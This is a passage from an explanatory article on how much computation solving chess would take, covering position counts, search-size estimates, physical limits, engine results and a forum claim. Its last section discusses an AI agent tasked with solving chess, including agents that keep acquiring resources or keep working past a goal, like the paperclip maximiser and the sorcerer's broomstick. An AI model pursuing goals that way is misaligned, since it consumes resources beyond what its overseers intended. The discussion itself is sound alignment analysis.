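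Tromp drew two million positions. He and several helpers, chiefly the programmer Peter Österlund, then determined whether each was legal, either by finding a game that leads to it or by proving that no such game exists. They found 112,754 legal positions, or 5.6 percent. Some positions have more than one number, and correcting for this lowers the result by about 2 percent:

0.0564 × 0.980 × 8.73 × 10⁴⁵ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴.

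The sampling error is about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. Tromp, posting as johntromp, had reported similar results from smaller samples in *On the number of chess positions*, a Chess.com discussion. An early sample gave (4.48 ± 0.37) × 10⁴⁴, and a sample of one million gave (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10⁴⁴. He offered $64 to anyone who could find a game leading to one of the 381 positions he had classified as illegal in the early sample.

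The method depends on sampling from a small enough set. Österlund pointed out that if each square could be empty or hold any of the twelve kinds of piece, there would be 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. A sample of two million from that set would almost certainly contain no legal position.

### Why the number of games overstates the work

There are about 10⁷⁵ times as many games as positions, because players can reach the same position in many ways. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 lead to the same position. A program that stores its results needs to solve each position only once.

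A proof also needs only one move at each turn of the player whose strategy it describes. This would reduce Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines to about 10⁶⁰, even if a program never recognised a repeated position. That is still far too many to search, so any realistic estimate has to start from the number of positions.

### The square-root estimate

A common rule of thumb is to take the square root of the number of positions. For chess this gives

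√(4.8 × 10⁴⁴) ≈ 2.2 × 10²².

The rule is based on the earlier result that a proof needs only about the square root of the number of final positions in a uniform tree. But that result is about lines of play, and no theorem extends it to distinct positions.

A simplified model shows why the rule might still be reasonable. Suppose White's pieces can stand in m arrangements and Black's can also stand in m, so there are m² positions. If White's strategy had exactly one arrangement for each of Black's, only m positions could arise, which is the square root of the total. In a real game, White's arrangement also depends on the order of Black's moves and on which pieces the players have exchanged, so more positions can arise.

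### Testing the rule on solved games

The following table compares the square root with the number of positions that programs actually searched. The last column divides one by the other.

| Game | Positions in the game | Square root | Positions searched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 9.6 × 10⁷ | 45 |
| Checkers | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁴ | 4,500 |
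| Othello | about 10²⁸ | about 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |

The square root is much too low in all three games. In Takizawa's Connect Four experiment, the program examined 45 times as many positions as the rule predicts even with perfect move ordering, so wasted searches are not the only reason for the difference.

The checkers and Othello programs had to find good moves themselves. The checkers figure covers only the forward search. Adding the 3.9 × 10¹³ positions in the endgame databases would raise the ratio to about 6,200. The Othello ratio is less certain because the figure of 10²⁸ positions is a rough estimate.

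If the search needed to weakly solve chess exceeded the square root of the number of possible positions by the same factor as in checkers, it would cover about 10²⁶ positions. With the Othello factor, it would cover 3.3 × 10²⁶.

The factor was larger for the larger game, so it may be wrong to apply it unchanged to chess. Another way to extrapolate is to express the number of positions searched as a power of the number of positions in the game. That power was 0.68 for checkers and 0.65 for Othello, compared with 0.5 for a square root. Applying these powers to chess gives between 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁰ positions to search. Two games are too few to show which method is better, so 10²⁶ could easily be too low by a factor of a thousand or more.

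Losing chess is an exception in the other direction. Watkins's search covered about 10¹⁶ positions. Nobody seems to have counted the positions in losing chess, but if there are about as many as in ordinary chess, his search was some two million times smaller than the square root of that number. The search was this small because captures are compulsory in losing chess, which limits the players' choices. Ordinary chess has no such rule. The number of positions is therefore a poor guide to the size of the search unless the games being compared offer similar amounts of choice.

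### From positions to years

At the speed Takizawa reported for Edax, a 3 GHz core searches 36 million Othello positions per second.

Chess programs are slower, because chess moves are harder to generate and positions take longer to evaluate. A more realistic speed comes from Watkins's work on losing chess, which searched 10¹⁶ positions in 200 to 300 years of processor time, or about 1.3 million positions per second per core, although he used processors from the early and middle 2010s.

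The following table shows how long a million cores would take at each speed if they could divide the work perfectly.

| Estimate for chess | Positions | At the Othello speed | At the losing chess speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2.2 × 10²² | 19 years | 530 years |
| Square root × checkers ratio | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 86,000 years | 2.4 million years |
| Square root × Othello ratio | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 290,000 years | 8 million years |

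With 10²⁹ positions, the search would take about 90 million years even at the Othello speed.

These times assume that computers and methods stop improving. The Othello search was about 15,000 times as large as the checkers search, which had finished 16 years earlier. Another increase of that size would be enough for the square-root estimate, and one more would reach 3.3 × 10²⁶. Such increases are not guaranteed, since they depend on faster computers and on how much computer time somebody is willing to spend on a game.

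A weak solution must also be usable in play. In the Othello proof, each stored result with 36 empty squares replaced a search of about a billion positions. A chess proof with the same proportions would store about 10¹⁷ positions out of a search of 10²⁶. Identifying one position among 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ takes 149 bits, or 19 bytes, so the file would be almost 2 million TB before compression. When play went beyond the stored positions, a single core would need about half a minute to search a billion positions at the Othello speed, or 13 minutes at the losing chess speed. Dividing the slower search among a few cores would bring it within Allis's limit of several minutes per move.

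### What could make the estimates wrong

The estimates could be too high because most legal positions would rarely arise in sensible play. Players rarely promote more than one or two pawns, but promotions allow an enormous variety of positions with extra rooks, knights and bishops. In Tromp's 2025 discussion, Richard Delorme, the author of Edax, objected that the sampled positions with many rooks and knights looked unlikely in real games. He suggested counting only plausible positions, but nobody has defined those precisely.

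Leaving out promotions gives a much smaller number. In 2015 Steinerberger proved that there are at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ legal arrangements of the board without promoted pieces, and Gourion later lowered this limit to 4 × 10³⁷. The square root of the number of arrangements is then at most 6 × 10¹⁸, only about four times the size of the Othello search. Multiplying it by the checkers or Othello ratio gives 3 × 10²² to 10²³.

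A chess proof can't ignore promotions, though. White may avoid unnecessary promotions of its own pawns, but its strategy must cover every promotion Black can force. johntromp pointed out that many positions from human games contain promoted pieces, and that most positions without them still look strange. Gourion's limit shows how much the estimate depends on which positions are counted, but a proof would have to include positions he left out.

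The proof would also be smaller if one side could reliably steer the game towards simple draws, because there would be fewer complicated positions to cover. If either side had a forced win, one proof tree would be enough instead of two, but halving the work hardly matters when the estimate is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

Chess may be harder to solve than its number of positions suggests. *Checkers Is Solved* distinguishes the size of a game from the difficulty of choosing good moves in it. Every game solved before checkers was small, easy to play well, or both. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, compared with about 10 in Othello. If a solver tries a bad move first, it can search for a long time without contributing anything to the proof.

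Chess lines can also be very long. An Othello game ends after at most 60 moves and a checkers game soon reaches the endgame databases, but a chess search may have to follow a defender through hundreds of moves while too many pieces remain for any tablebase. Without its databases, the checkers proof might have needed about ten million times as many positions, so the checkers ratio could be far too low for chess, where databases help less.

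The time estimates omit several other factors. Processors working on the same search duplicate some of each other's work, and they have to share a memory of solved positions that would be far larger than any that exists. Takizawa's count also leaves out the time Edax took to estimate the value of almost three million positions before the proof began.

In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a new estimate of the work needed to weakly solve chess, or an attempt to do it, including with current AI systems or formal proof checkers. Tromp's January 2025 post explained his existing count. A formal proof checker could show that a search program is free of logical errors, which would address one of the main doubts about the checkers and Othello proofs, but it would not reduce the number of positions the program has to search.

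### The cost of a strong solution

A strong solution has to cover all 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions, almost five billion billion times as many as a search of 10²⁶. A million cores working at the Othello speed would need about 4 × 10²³ years to visit each position once, while the universe is less than 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Storage would be just as hard. At 0.35 bits per position, as in the Syzygy tablebases, the table would take up about 2 × 10³¹ TB. A block of silicon storing one bit on every atom would have to weigh about 8 × 10¹⁸ kg to hold it, more than the Earth's atmosphere.

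Another argument against solving chess is physical and goes back to the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann, who proposed in 1962 that no computer can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass.

Bremermann combined two results from physics. A computer of mass m contains an energy of mc², where c is the speed of light, and it can't use more than this to represent information. According to the uncertainty principle, distinguishing two energies that differ by ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. If the computer uses an energy of ΔE for each bit, it can hold mc²/ΔE bits at once and read each of them ΔE/h times per second. The amount ΔE cancels out, which leaves a maximum rate of

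mc²/h bits per second.

For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷, which Bremermann rounded up. He called the limit a conjecture because his argument did not cover every complication.

A computer as heavy as the Earth, running at this limit for ten billion years, would process about 4 × 10⁹² bits, so it could not examine 10¹²⁰ games even if each took only one bit. Bremermann concluded in 1965 that no computer would ever search the entire game tree of chess.

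Solving chess does not require searching the entire game tree. Suppose that examining a position takes a million bits of processing. A weak solution that searches 10²⁶ positions would then take 10³² bits, which one gram of matter at Bremermann's limit could process in a tiny fraction of a second. A strong solution would take the same gram about 40 minutes. The limit therefore rules out listing every game, but not finding a weak or a strong solution. These times are not predictions, because real computers are nowhere near the limit.

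Heat is a more serious restriction. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Erasing just one bit per position to build the complete table would use more energy than the world now consumes in 2,000 years. A weak solution that erased a million bits for each of 10²⁶ positions would use at least 80,000 kilowatt-hours, which is affordable. Today's computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, but physics does not appear to prevent a weak solution.

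### Chess on larger boards

Size alone doesn't make a game hard to solve. In *Combinatorial Games*, Fraenkel (1996) places nim, an easy game, in the same family as chess. He later argued in the *ICGA Journal* that the number of moves doesn't explain why chess is hard, since nim can offer more and still has a very simple winning strategy.

A game of Nim with 45 piles of nine matches, for example, has 10⁴⁵ possible positions, about twice as many as chess. Yet the first player can win by taking one whole pile, pairing up the other 44, and then answering each move by taking the same number of matches from the other pile in the pair.

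The best evidence against a shortcut of this kind for chess is a theorem that Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981. They extended chess to n × n boards, with one king per side and more of the other pieces as the board grows, and removed the fifty-move rule. They then asked how the time needed to decide whether White can force a win from a given position increases with n.

They proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the set of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning the number of steps is at most 2 raised to some fixed power of n, such as 2^(n²). A complete problem is one of the hardest in the set, because a program can quickly translate every other problem in the set into it.

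The easy half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to EXPTIME. Each of the n² squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, and working backwards from checkmate through all of them takes exponential time.

For the other half, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein used a logic game already known to be EXPTIME-complete. Two players take turns switching variables between true and false, and a player loses if a certain formula becomes true. They showed how to turn any such game into a chess position that imitates it. Walls of blocked pieces fill most of the board. Each variable has a rook that can stand on one of two squares, representing true and false, and the rook's position determines which of two channels a queen can use to attack. Other channels force the players to take their turns in the right order. White can force a win in the chess position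 exactly when the corresponding player can force a win in the logic game.

Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The hardest problems in EXPTIME, which include n × n chess, therefore have no such method either.

However, the theorem proves nothing about chess on an 8 × 8 board, because it only describes how the time grows as n increases. At n = 8, an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 256, while a polynomial method that takes n⁵⁰ steps needs about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, more than the number of legal chess positions. On a board of fixed size, a program could in principle look up every answer in a precomputed table, so the time would not grow at all.

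The theorem also covers arbitrary positions, including the artificial ones used in the proof. The usual starting position might be much easier to solve than these, even on very large boards. A method designed only for the 8 × 8 starting position wouldn't contradict the theorem.

Fraenkel nevertheless considers the theorem a reason to think chess has no easy strategy, and this seems fair. A simple formula like the one for nim would probably work on boards of every size, and the theorem rules out any fast method that works that generally. Any shortcut for ordinary chess would have to depend on something particular to the 8 × 8 board or to the positions reachable from its starting position.

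### When a position's value depends on earlier moves

Tromp's count of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions does not distinguish positions by the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, although this number can change the result under the fifty-move rule. Distinguishing them would multiply the count by up to a hundred and its square root by up to ten.

A solver can avoid most of this increase. If White can force a win when 60 moves by the two players have passed without a capture or pawn move, the same strategy also wins after only 20, because White then has more time. The program therefore needs to store only the highest count at which each win still works. To prove a draw, it can often ignore the count, because the fifty-move rule never turns a draw into a loss. The count matters when a position is lost without the rule but might be a draw with it.

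Repetition is another complication, because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess Position*, a program has to remember up to 100 earlier positions to apply the rule exactly. Shannon left this rule out of his definition of a position for simplicity. Treating every possible history as a separate position would make the search impossibly large.

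Programs usually save time by counting the first repetition as a draw, but this can produce a wrong result. Suppose White has a winning move in position A. The program first tries a different move, which leads to position X, and finds that Black can force the game back to A. Since A has already occurred, it scores the line as a draw and stores X as drawn. It then finds White's winning move from A, so the stored result for X may be wrong.

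Later the program reaches X by another route that does not pass through A. The stored result is a draw, but X is a win for White, because Black can do no better than go to A, where White plays the winning move. A proof that treated X as a draw would be wrong. The checkers group had to deal with the same problem.

A chess solver proving a win for White can avoid the problem by storing how many moves remain until mate. If White always chooses the quickest win, this number falls with every move, so the game can't return to an earlier position. This also holds under the fifty-move rule, because returning to a position with a higher fifty-move count can never bring White closer to mate.

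To prove that White can at least draw, the solver can look for a set of positions that White never has to leave. The set must contain no checkmates against White, and White must be able to answer every Black move with a move that leads back into the set. White then never loses, regardless of how the game reached the set or how often a position repeats. The blocked position in Gardner's minichess, where White moves a knight back and forth, is a small example.

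The repetition rule can't change the value of the starting position, because a player with a forced win can win without repeating, and a player who only needs a draw has no reason to avoid repetition. A solver can therefore leave the rule out of the proof, as long as it never stores a draw that depends on the moves leading to the position.

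## Why strong chess engines have not solved chess

Chess engines are much stronger than any human player, and their games suggest that perfect play leads to a draw. The games do not prove this, because engines choose moves by estimating which are best and examine only a tiny fraction of the positions a proof would have to cover.

### How often the strongest players draw

The clearest evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines. In the 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 17 players met each other once, making 136 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), written for the organiser, the International Correspondence Chess Federation, lists 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Ten players shared the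 title.

Engines playing each other in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) draw much less often. The blog My TCEC Experience gives a draw rate of 52 percent for the 100-game final of season 26 (*Season 26 superfinal statistics*, 2024) and 47 percent for season 27 (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025).

However, the organisers choose the opening moves of these games, often to give one side an advantage, because the engines would otherwise draw too many games. Some of the resulting positions may be lost for one side even with perfect play, so a decisive game from one of them is not evidence against the normal starting position being a draw. The TCEC figures therefore don't show how often the engines draw from balanced openings.

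| Competition | Opening moves | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence final, 2022–2025 | players' choice | 136 | 93%, the rest due to a death |
| TCEC final, season 26 | imposed | 100 | 52% |
| TCEC final, season 27 | imposed | 100 | 47% |
| TCEC final, season 28, first half | imposed | 50 | 38% |
| Online amateur league, 2026 | players' choice, shuffled pieces | 101 | 8% |

The season 28 figure comes from My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025). In the most recent final, in 2026, Stockfish beat the engine Reckless 59 points to 41, according to TalkChess' *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

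Draws generally become more common as players improve. The last row shows statistics that Lichess4545 (2026) published for an online league. Only 8 of the league's 101 games were draws, compared with 25 of 34, or 74 percent, in the match between Capablanca and Alekhine that Shannon cited. The comparison is rough because the league plays Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

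We would expect this trend if chess is a draw. A player can then lose only by making a mistake, and stronger players make fewer losing mistakes. If White had a forced win that was reasonably easy to find, correspondence players with engines would probably have found it by now.

In TCEC season 26, by contrast, the draw rate fell from 64.4 percent in League 1 to 59.4 percent in the stronger Premier Division and 52 percent in the final. The imposed openings also affect the results, so these figures don't show that better engines draw less often.

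### Why the games are not a proof

The correspondence result limits how often such players win, but not what perfect play could achieve. If every game independently had a probability p of producing a winner, the probability of 126 draws in a row would be

(1 − p)¹²⁶,

which is below 5 percent once p exceeds about 2.4 percent. So wins between these players are probably rare. But White could still have a winning strategy that none of them found. Some seven-piece endings take more than 500 moves to win, and a similarly long win from the starting position could easily go unnoticed. Engines might miss it because they normally skip moves that look bad in a shallow search, including some whose advantage would only appear much later.

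A proof that Black can draw must include an answer to every White move, however bad it looks. In the Chess.com discussion *Chess will never be solved, here's why*, a member called Elroch counted the positions a complete solution needs after the first two plies. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which gives 400 positions. Black's strategy needs one reply to each first move, while White's needs one first move and a way to meet each of the 20 replies. Each strategy therefore includes 20 positions, and they share one, so a complete solution includes 39 of the 400. It must cover first moves such as 1.a4 even though engines rate them as weak.

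Agreement between engines does not rule out a mistake either. In game 94 of the season 27 final, Stockfish's score indicated a win while its opponent Leela's was close to zero, so at least one of them was wrong. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) notes that such large differences have become rare in these finals. But if two engines make the same mistake, their scores agree and nothing in the game reveals it. Correspondence players can easily share errors in this way because many of them use the same engines.

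The usual way of estimating an advantage can fail even in a simple position. In one example, White has a king on b5, a bishop on e3 and a pawn on a5, while Black has only a king on a8. A bishop is worth about three pawns, so White is about four pawns ahead. An engine that only counted material would evaluate the position as winning for White, but tablebases show that it is a draw.

The pawn has to promote on a8, a light square, but White's bishop can move only on dark squares, so it can never drive the Black king out of the corner. If White takes away the king's other squares, the game is drawn by stalemate. Programmers can teach an engine this exception or let it use a tablebase, but neither covers every position with more pieces.

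In a more complicated case, from the season 27 final, one side had a queen against a rook but could not break through the defence, which players call a fortress. Stockfish's score indicated a win for a while, but the game ended in a draw.

The results of that final also show that both engines still make mistakes. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. If both played perfectly, White would get the same result in both games and every pair would end level. Stockfish won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47. Each pair can add at most two to its lead of 17 wins, so Stockfish must have won at least nine pairs, and Leela must have made a mistake in each of them. Leela won some pairs too, so Stockfish also made mistakes. According to Chessdom, each season's Stockfish is clearly stronger than the previous one, which would be impossible if the earlier version had already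 been perfect.

### The claim that chess could be solved in five years

The most persistent claim that current engines could solve chess is attributed to Evgeny Sveshnikov, a grandmaster known for his work on openings. ChessBase's *Remembering Evgeny Sveshnikov (11 February 1950 to 18 August 2021)* describes how a popular opening came to be named after him. A Chess.com member called tygxc repeatedly quotes him as saying that, with five years, good assistants and the latest computers, he would "bring all openings to technical endgames and 'close' chess".

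The origin of this quotation is unclear. In the fullest version of the argument, tygxc lists five references, but none for Sveshnikov's words. The claim does not appear in Angelmann's *Interview with GM Evgeny Sveshnikov* either, where Sveshnikov complained that databases had left too little room for creativity. One participant in the Chess.com discussion suggested that the claim might have been a boast at a dinner party.

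Even if the quotation is genuine, the speaker didn't promise a weak solution. Analysing an opening until it reaches a "technical endgame" normally means following the sensible moves to a position that experts know how to play. Elroch read the remark this way and thought such work might convince a chess player without being a solution. But tygxc turned the remark into a claim about weakly solving chess, with a budget of $3 million for three grandmasters and three powerful computers.

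The calculation starts with the number of legal positions and reduces it in three steps:

| Step | Positions left |
|---|---|
| All legal positions | 10⁴⁴ |
| Keep only "sensible" positions | 10³⁶ |
| Take the square root | 10¹⁸ |
| Keep about a tenth of the openings | 10¹⁷ |

At a billion positions per second, one computer could examine 10¹⁷ positions in 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. Three computers would finish with plenty of time to spare.

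The first step relies on a guess. In an earlier post, tygxc divided a range of 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁴ positions by a million, using a conjecture by Tromp about how few positions are sensible, and chose 10³⁶ from the resulting range of 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

The second step uses the square-root rule, but the searches that solved checkers and Othello were thousands of times larger than the rule predicts. The third step counts a saving twice. If Black can draw with 1...e5 against 1.e4, the search can skip 1...c5, but the square root is already supposed to account for Black needing only one reply.

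The final number is also implausibly small, because it would make the search for chess about one-fifteenth the size of the one Takizawa needed for Othello. If chess instead requires searching 10²⁶ positions, the same three computers would take about a billion years.

#### Which moves the plan ignores

Part of the plan is sound. A proof that Black can draw needs only one Black move in each position, and an engine's estimates can guide the search, as they did in Takizawa's proof. Some participants objected that the engine's estimates would have to be perfect, but tygxc correctly replied that the tablebases would provide the final result of each line.

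The plan mistakenly ignores White's moves as well. It considers only four in each position, assuming that the best move will be among the engine's top four. It leaves out first moves such as 1.a4, which tygxc says do less to "oppose" a draw than 1.e4 or 1.d4. It also leaves out apparent blunders such as 1.e4 e5 2.Ba6, where White gives up a bishop for nothing, because calculating every line to checkmate would take too long. Such lopsided positions accounted for much of the work in solving checkers and Othello.

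The omissions add up quickly. If White has 35 legal moves at each of ten turns and the plan considers four, it covers

(4/35)¹⁰, or about one in 2.6 billion,

of the lines that Black's strategy would have to answer. Different lines can lead to the same position, so the fraction of positions would be larger, but the rest would still need answers.

In a later post, tygxc acknowledged that a line ending in a tablebase draw shows Black's moves were good enough to draw but doesn't show that White had no winning alternative. The plan therefore depends on the engine never leaving out a winning move for White. To support this assumption, *I have proven Sveshnikov right*, another Chess.com discussion, offers four rook endings in which the engine's first choice was correct according to the tablebases. Each has only seven pieces, so they are weak evidence for how the engine performs in positions with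 26, where tygxc wants most of the search to begin.

Another argument is that, with 60 hours per move, the engine's top four moves will omit the best one in only one of 10²⁰ positions. That figure is an extrapolation, and the plan doesn't allow enough time per position for it to apply. If the 60 hours refer to a desktop computer, which tygxc considers a thousand times slower than the proposed machines, each decision would take one of those machines 3.6 minutes. Three machines could then make about 2.2 million decisions in five years, far fewer than the 10¹⁷ needed to cover every position.

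Even a reliable error rate would not make the result a proof. Elroch compared treating it as one to measuring a random sample of people and concluding that nobody in the world is above a certain height, when one unmeasured person could be taller. In reply, tygxc said that inductive reasoning, which draws general conclusions from examples, is "just as valid as deductive". Induction is a reasonable way to judge whether chess is likely to be a draw, but a weak solution has to work against any opposition, so one overlooked winning move for White would refute it.

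The plan would probably produce excellent opening analysis and might reveal unexpected wins or draws. It would also show how many positions a serious search of one opening has to examine, which is currently a guess. A weak solution would still require answers to every White move the analysis left out, including the bad ones.

### What an engine that never lost would establish

Suppose an engine played a million games as Black against strong opponents and never lost. If the games were independent, its chance of losing another game against similar opponents would probably be below three in a million. That record would be very strong evidence that the engine was hard to beat, and further evidence that Black can draw.

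But it would not prove that Black can draw, because the opponents might all have missed the same win. Even a million games cover very few of the possible lines. If White has 35 choices at each turn and the engine always gives the same reply in the same position, there are about 64 billion ways to play White's first seven moves. A million different games would cover fewer than one in 60,000 of them.

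The engine might still be playing a perfect drawing strategy. If chess is a draw, an engine that could not lose with either colour would provide the moves a weak solution needs, but not the proof that they work against every opponent. That proof would require a complete proof tree built around the engine's replies. A strong engine would make it unnecessary to search many bad moves for its own side, but it would not make the tree itself smaller.

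## An agent told to weakly solve chess: what makes the goal achievable

Weakly solving chess is an achievable goal because a finite computation would complete it, even though nobody can afford that computation today.

These facts conflict only if "achievable" means "practical". Counting aloud to a trillion is achievable in the sense that the count would eventually end, although nobody will do it because it would take almost 32,000 years at one number per second. Counting to the largest whole number is impossible because no such number exists.

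Solving chess, like counting to a trillion, is a task that can be finished. Chess has a finite number of legal positions, and a program that worked through them all would solve the game. Even the much smaller search needed for a weak solution would probably take a million processor cores tens of thousands of years or more.

An agent told to weakly solve chess can succeed whatever the result of perfect play turns out to be. If it were told instead to prove that White can force a win, the task might be impossible, because no such proof exists if chess is a draw.

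Even a very intelligent agent could have such a narrow goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's intelligence puts almost no restriction on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from this that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily decide that computing decimals of pi is silly and take up art instead. Likewise, a highly intelligent agent told to solve chess would not necessarily abandon that goal for another.

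Telling an agent to solve chess doesn't guarantee that it adopts this goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers intended. Solving chess has an end point, but this matters only if the agent is actually trying to solve chess.

### Four properties of a goal

A goal can be closed-ended, have bounded utility, have a time limit, or have a resource limit. It can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often confuse them.

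A closed-ended goal has a definite endpoint, after which nothing more counts towards it. Weakly solving chess is closed-ended because a second complete weak solution would add nothing to the first. Making as many paperclips as possible is open-ended because one more paperclip is always better.

The forum post *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* argues that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has accomplished its main goal. An agent that wanted more processors only to solve chess would have no use for them once it was satisfied that it had solved the game.

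Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung instead distinguish open-ended from closed-ended goals by whether they are restricted in time and space. By their definition, "maximize pleasure" is open-ended and "have fun tonight" is closed-ended. But "have fun tonight" has no clear point of completion, since even a good evening could usually be better. Weakly solving chess has a point of completion but no restriction on where or when the agent works, so on a literal reading of their definition it is open-ended.

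They use the distinction to argue that extreme amounts of power or resources would promote many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. Restrictions in time and space clearly matter to that argument. But whether an agent could ever finish depends on whether its goal has a point of completion.

The second property, bounded utility, concerns how the agent scores outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and it is bounded if the numbers have both an upper and a lower limit. The simplest choice for chess is

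U = 1 if the agent has produced a correct weak solution, and U = 0 otherwise.

A designer has to choose this function, because the goal doesn't specify one. Suppose instead that the agent loses a point for every day on which chess remains unsolved. The losses stop when the agent finishes, but the score has no lower limit, so this utility function is unbounded. A poorly chosen score can also change the goal. An agent that earns a point for every position it solves would gain by continuing past the weak solution until it had solved every legal position, which amounts to a strong solution.

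Bounded utility doesn't create an end point either. Suppose making n paperclips has a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One paperclip gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. The utility stays below 1, but every additional paperclip raises it. Bostrom also mentions an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. This goal has an end point. Its utility could be n/32 up to 32 paperclips and stay at 1 after that.

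A goal is limited in time if nothing that happens after a certain moment counts toward it. Weakly solving chess has no such limit, since a solution found in a thousand years would still count. Adding "as soon as possible" would reward speed but wouldn't set a deadline.

A limit on resources restricts what the agent may use, such as processors, electricity or money. To weakly solve chess, the agent must find a strategy that runs on "reasonable resources", but it may use any number of computers to find that strategy.

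Designers can add a deadline and a resource limit, but the goal may then become impossible. In ten years, a million cores could search about 1.1 × 10²² positions at the Othello speed, roughly one nine-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that a weak solution might need. An agent told to weakly solve chess within these limits would probably fail. It could certainly work on chess for ten years and report its results, but the report might not contain a solution.

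The following examples show how the properties can come apart.

| Goal | Closed-ended | Bounded utility | Time limit | Resource limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly solve chess, scored 1 or 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weakly solve chess, losing a point per day until then | yes | no | no | no |
| Make paperclips, scored 1 − 1/2ⁿ | no | yes | no | no |
| Make as many paperclips as possible before midnight | no | no | yes | no |
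| Calculate digits of pi, using at most 100 watts | no | no | no | yes |
| Weakly solve chess by 2040 on at most a million cores, scored 1 or 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*Task goal*, an article on the forum LessWrong, sets a stricter standard. It defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Its main example is the broomstick told to fill a cauldron with water in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" story. If the broomstick has until one o'clock and the result is either satisfactory or not, the goal has an end point, bounded utility and a deadline. The broomstick may still keep pouring, because each bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. Only a limit on effort or resources would directly restrict how much it does.

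### What makes chess a good example

The rules of chess are exact, so a programmer can define a correct solution without referring to anything outside the game. This is rarely possible for goals in the physical world. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. That goal has an end point too, but somebody would have to decide where the island ends and how large a grain can be before it counts as a pebble. The sea would also move the sand during the count.

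The designer still has to settle a few details of the chess goal. These include which drawing rules apply, because FIDE has changed the fifty-move rule before, and what counts as "reasonable resources", such as five minutes per move on a particular computer.

This second detail affects whether the goal is achievable. A finite search is certain to produce a strategy for each side, but nobody has proved that any such strategy for chess is compact enough to run on a reasonable computer. If none is, the agent could prove the value of the starting position but not produce a weak solution in Allis's sense. A stored proof would take up almost 2 million TB by the rough estimate, which is enormous by today's standards, though a future computer might be able to hold it.

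The task also has a definite end. Each position solved leaves one fewer to solve, so a search that stores its results has to finish. The agent might not know whether it will need to solve 10²³ positions or 10³⁰, but it can calculate an upper limit before it starts.

Other people can run a verification program, like the one Watkins published for losing chess, to check the result without trusting the agent. A single line in which the strategy fails would refute the result.

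Checking a proof of chess would still be a huge job. The finished proof for checkers used about 22 percent of the positions that the manager had sent to the solvers, and the one for losing chess used about half a percent of the searches. If checking a chess proof meant repeating between half a percent and 22 percent of a search of 10²⁶ positions, it would take a million cores between about 440 and 19,000 years. Until a full check became practical, people could check only a sample of the proof.

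Finally, the answer doesn't depend on human tastes. Two correct programs using the same rules must agree on the value of the starting position, even if people disagree about which checkmate is the most beautiful or which opening is the most interesting. The agent therefore doesn't need to find out what people want or whether they have changed their minds, as it would if its goal were to make them happy.

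### Comparing chess with other objectives

Small changes to the wording can remove the end point or make it much harder to reach.

| Objective | Does it have an end point? |
|---|---|
| Weakly solve chess | Yes, when the value of the starting position and a strategy for each side are established |
| Strongly solve chess | Yes, when the agent can play correctly from every legal position |
| Win as many chess games as possible | No, because another win always counts |
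| Find the shortest proof of the value of chess | Yes, but the agent may be unable to tell that it has reached it |
| Calculate the digits of pi | No, because the digits never end |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | No, because another paperclip always counts |

An agent told to weakly solve chess could use far more resources to strongly solve it and still achieve the goal, because the goal sets a minimum for what the agent must produce but no maximum.

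Winning as many games as possible is a different kind of goal from weakly solving chess. Crawford (2023), on the Roots of Progress blog, points out that a chess-playing robot could play better with more memory, more processing power or a better algorithm, and that the same is true of calculating pi. Unlike calculating pi, though, playing chess has a limit, because a program that had the value of every position could always preserve the best available result, and more computing power could not improve on that.

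Even perfect play would not complete the goal of winning as many games as possible. If chess is a draw, a perfect player can win only when its opponents make mistakes, so the number of games it wins depends on who they are and how many games they play. More computing power might still help it find drawn positions in which a particular opponent is likely to make a mistake. The goal of winning the next game does have an end point, but it may be impossible against a perfect opponent.

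Finding the shortest proof looks open-ended because there often seems to be room for improvement, but it does have an end point. Suppose the agent has stored a proof in a file of N bits. There are exactly

2ᴺ − 1

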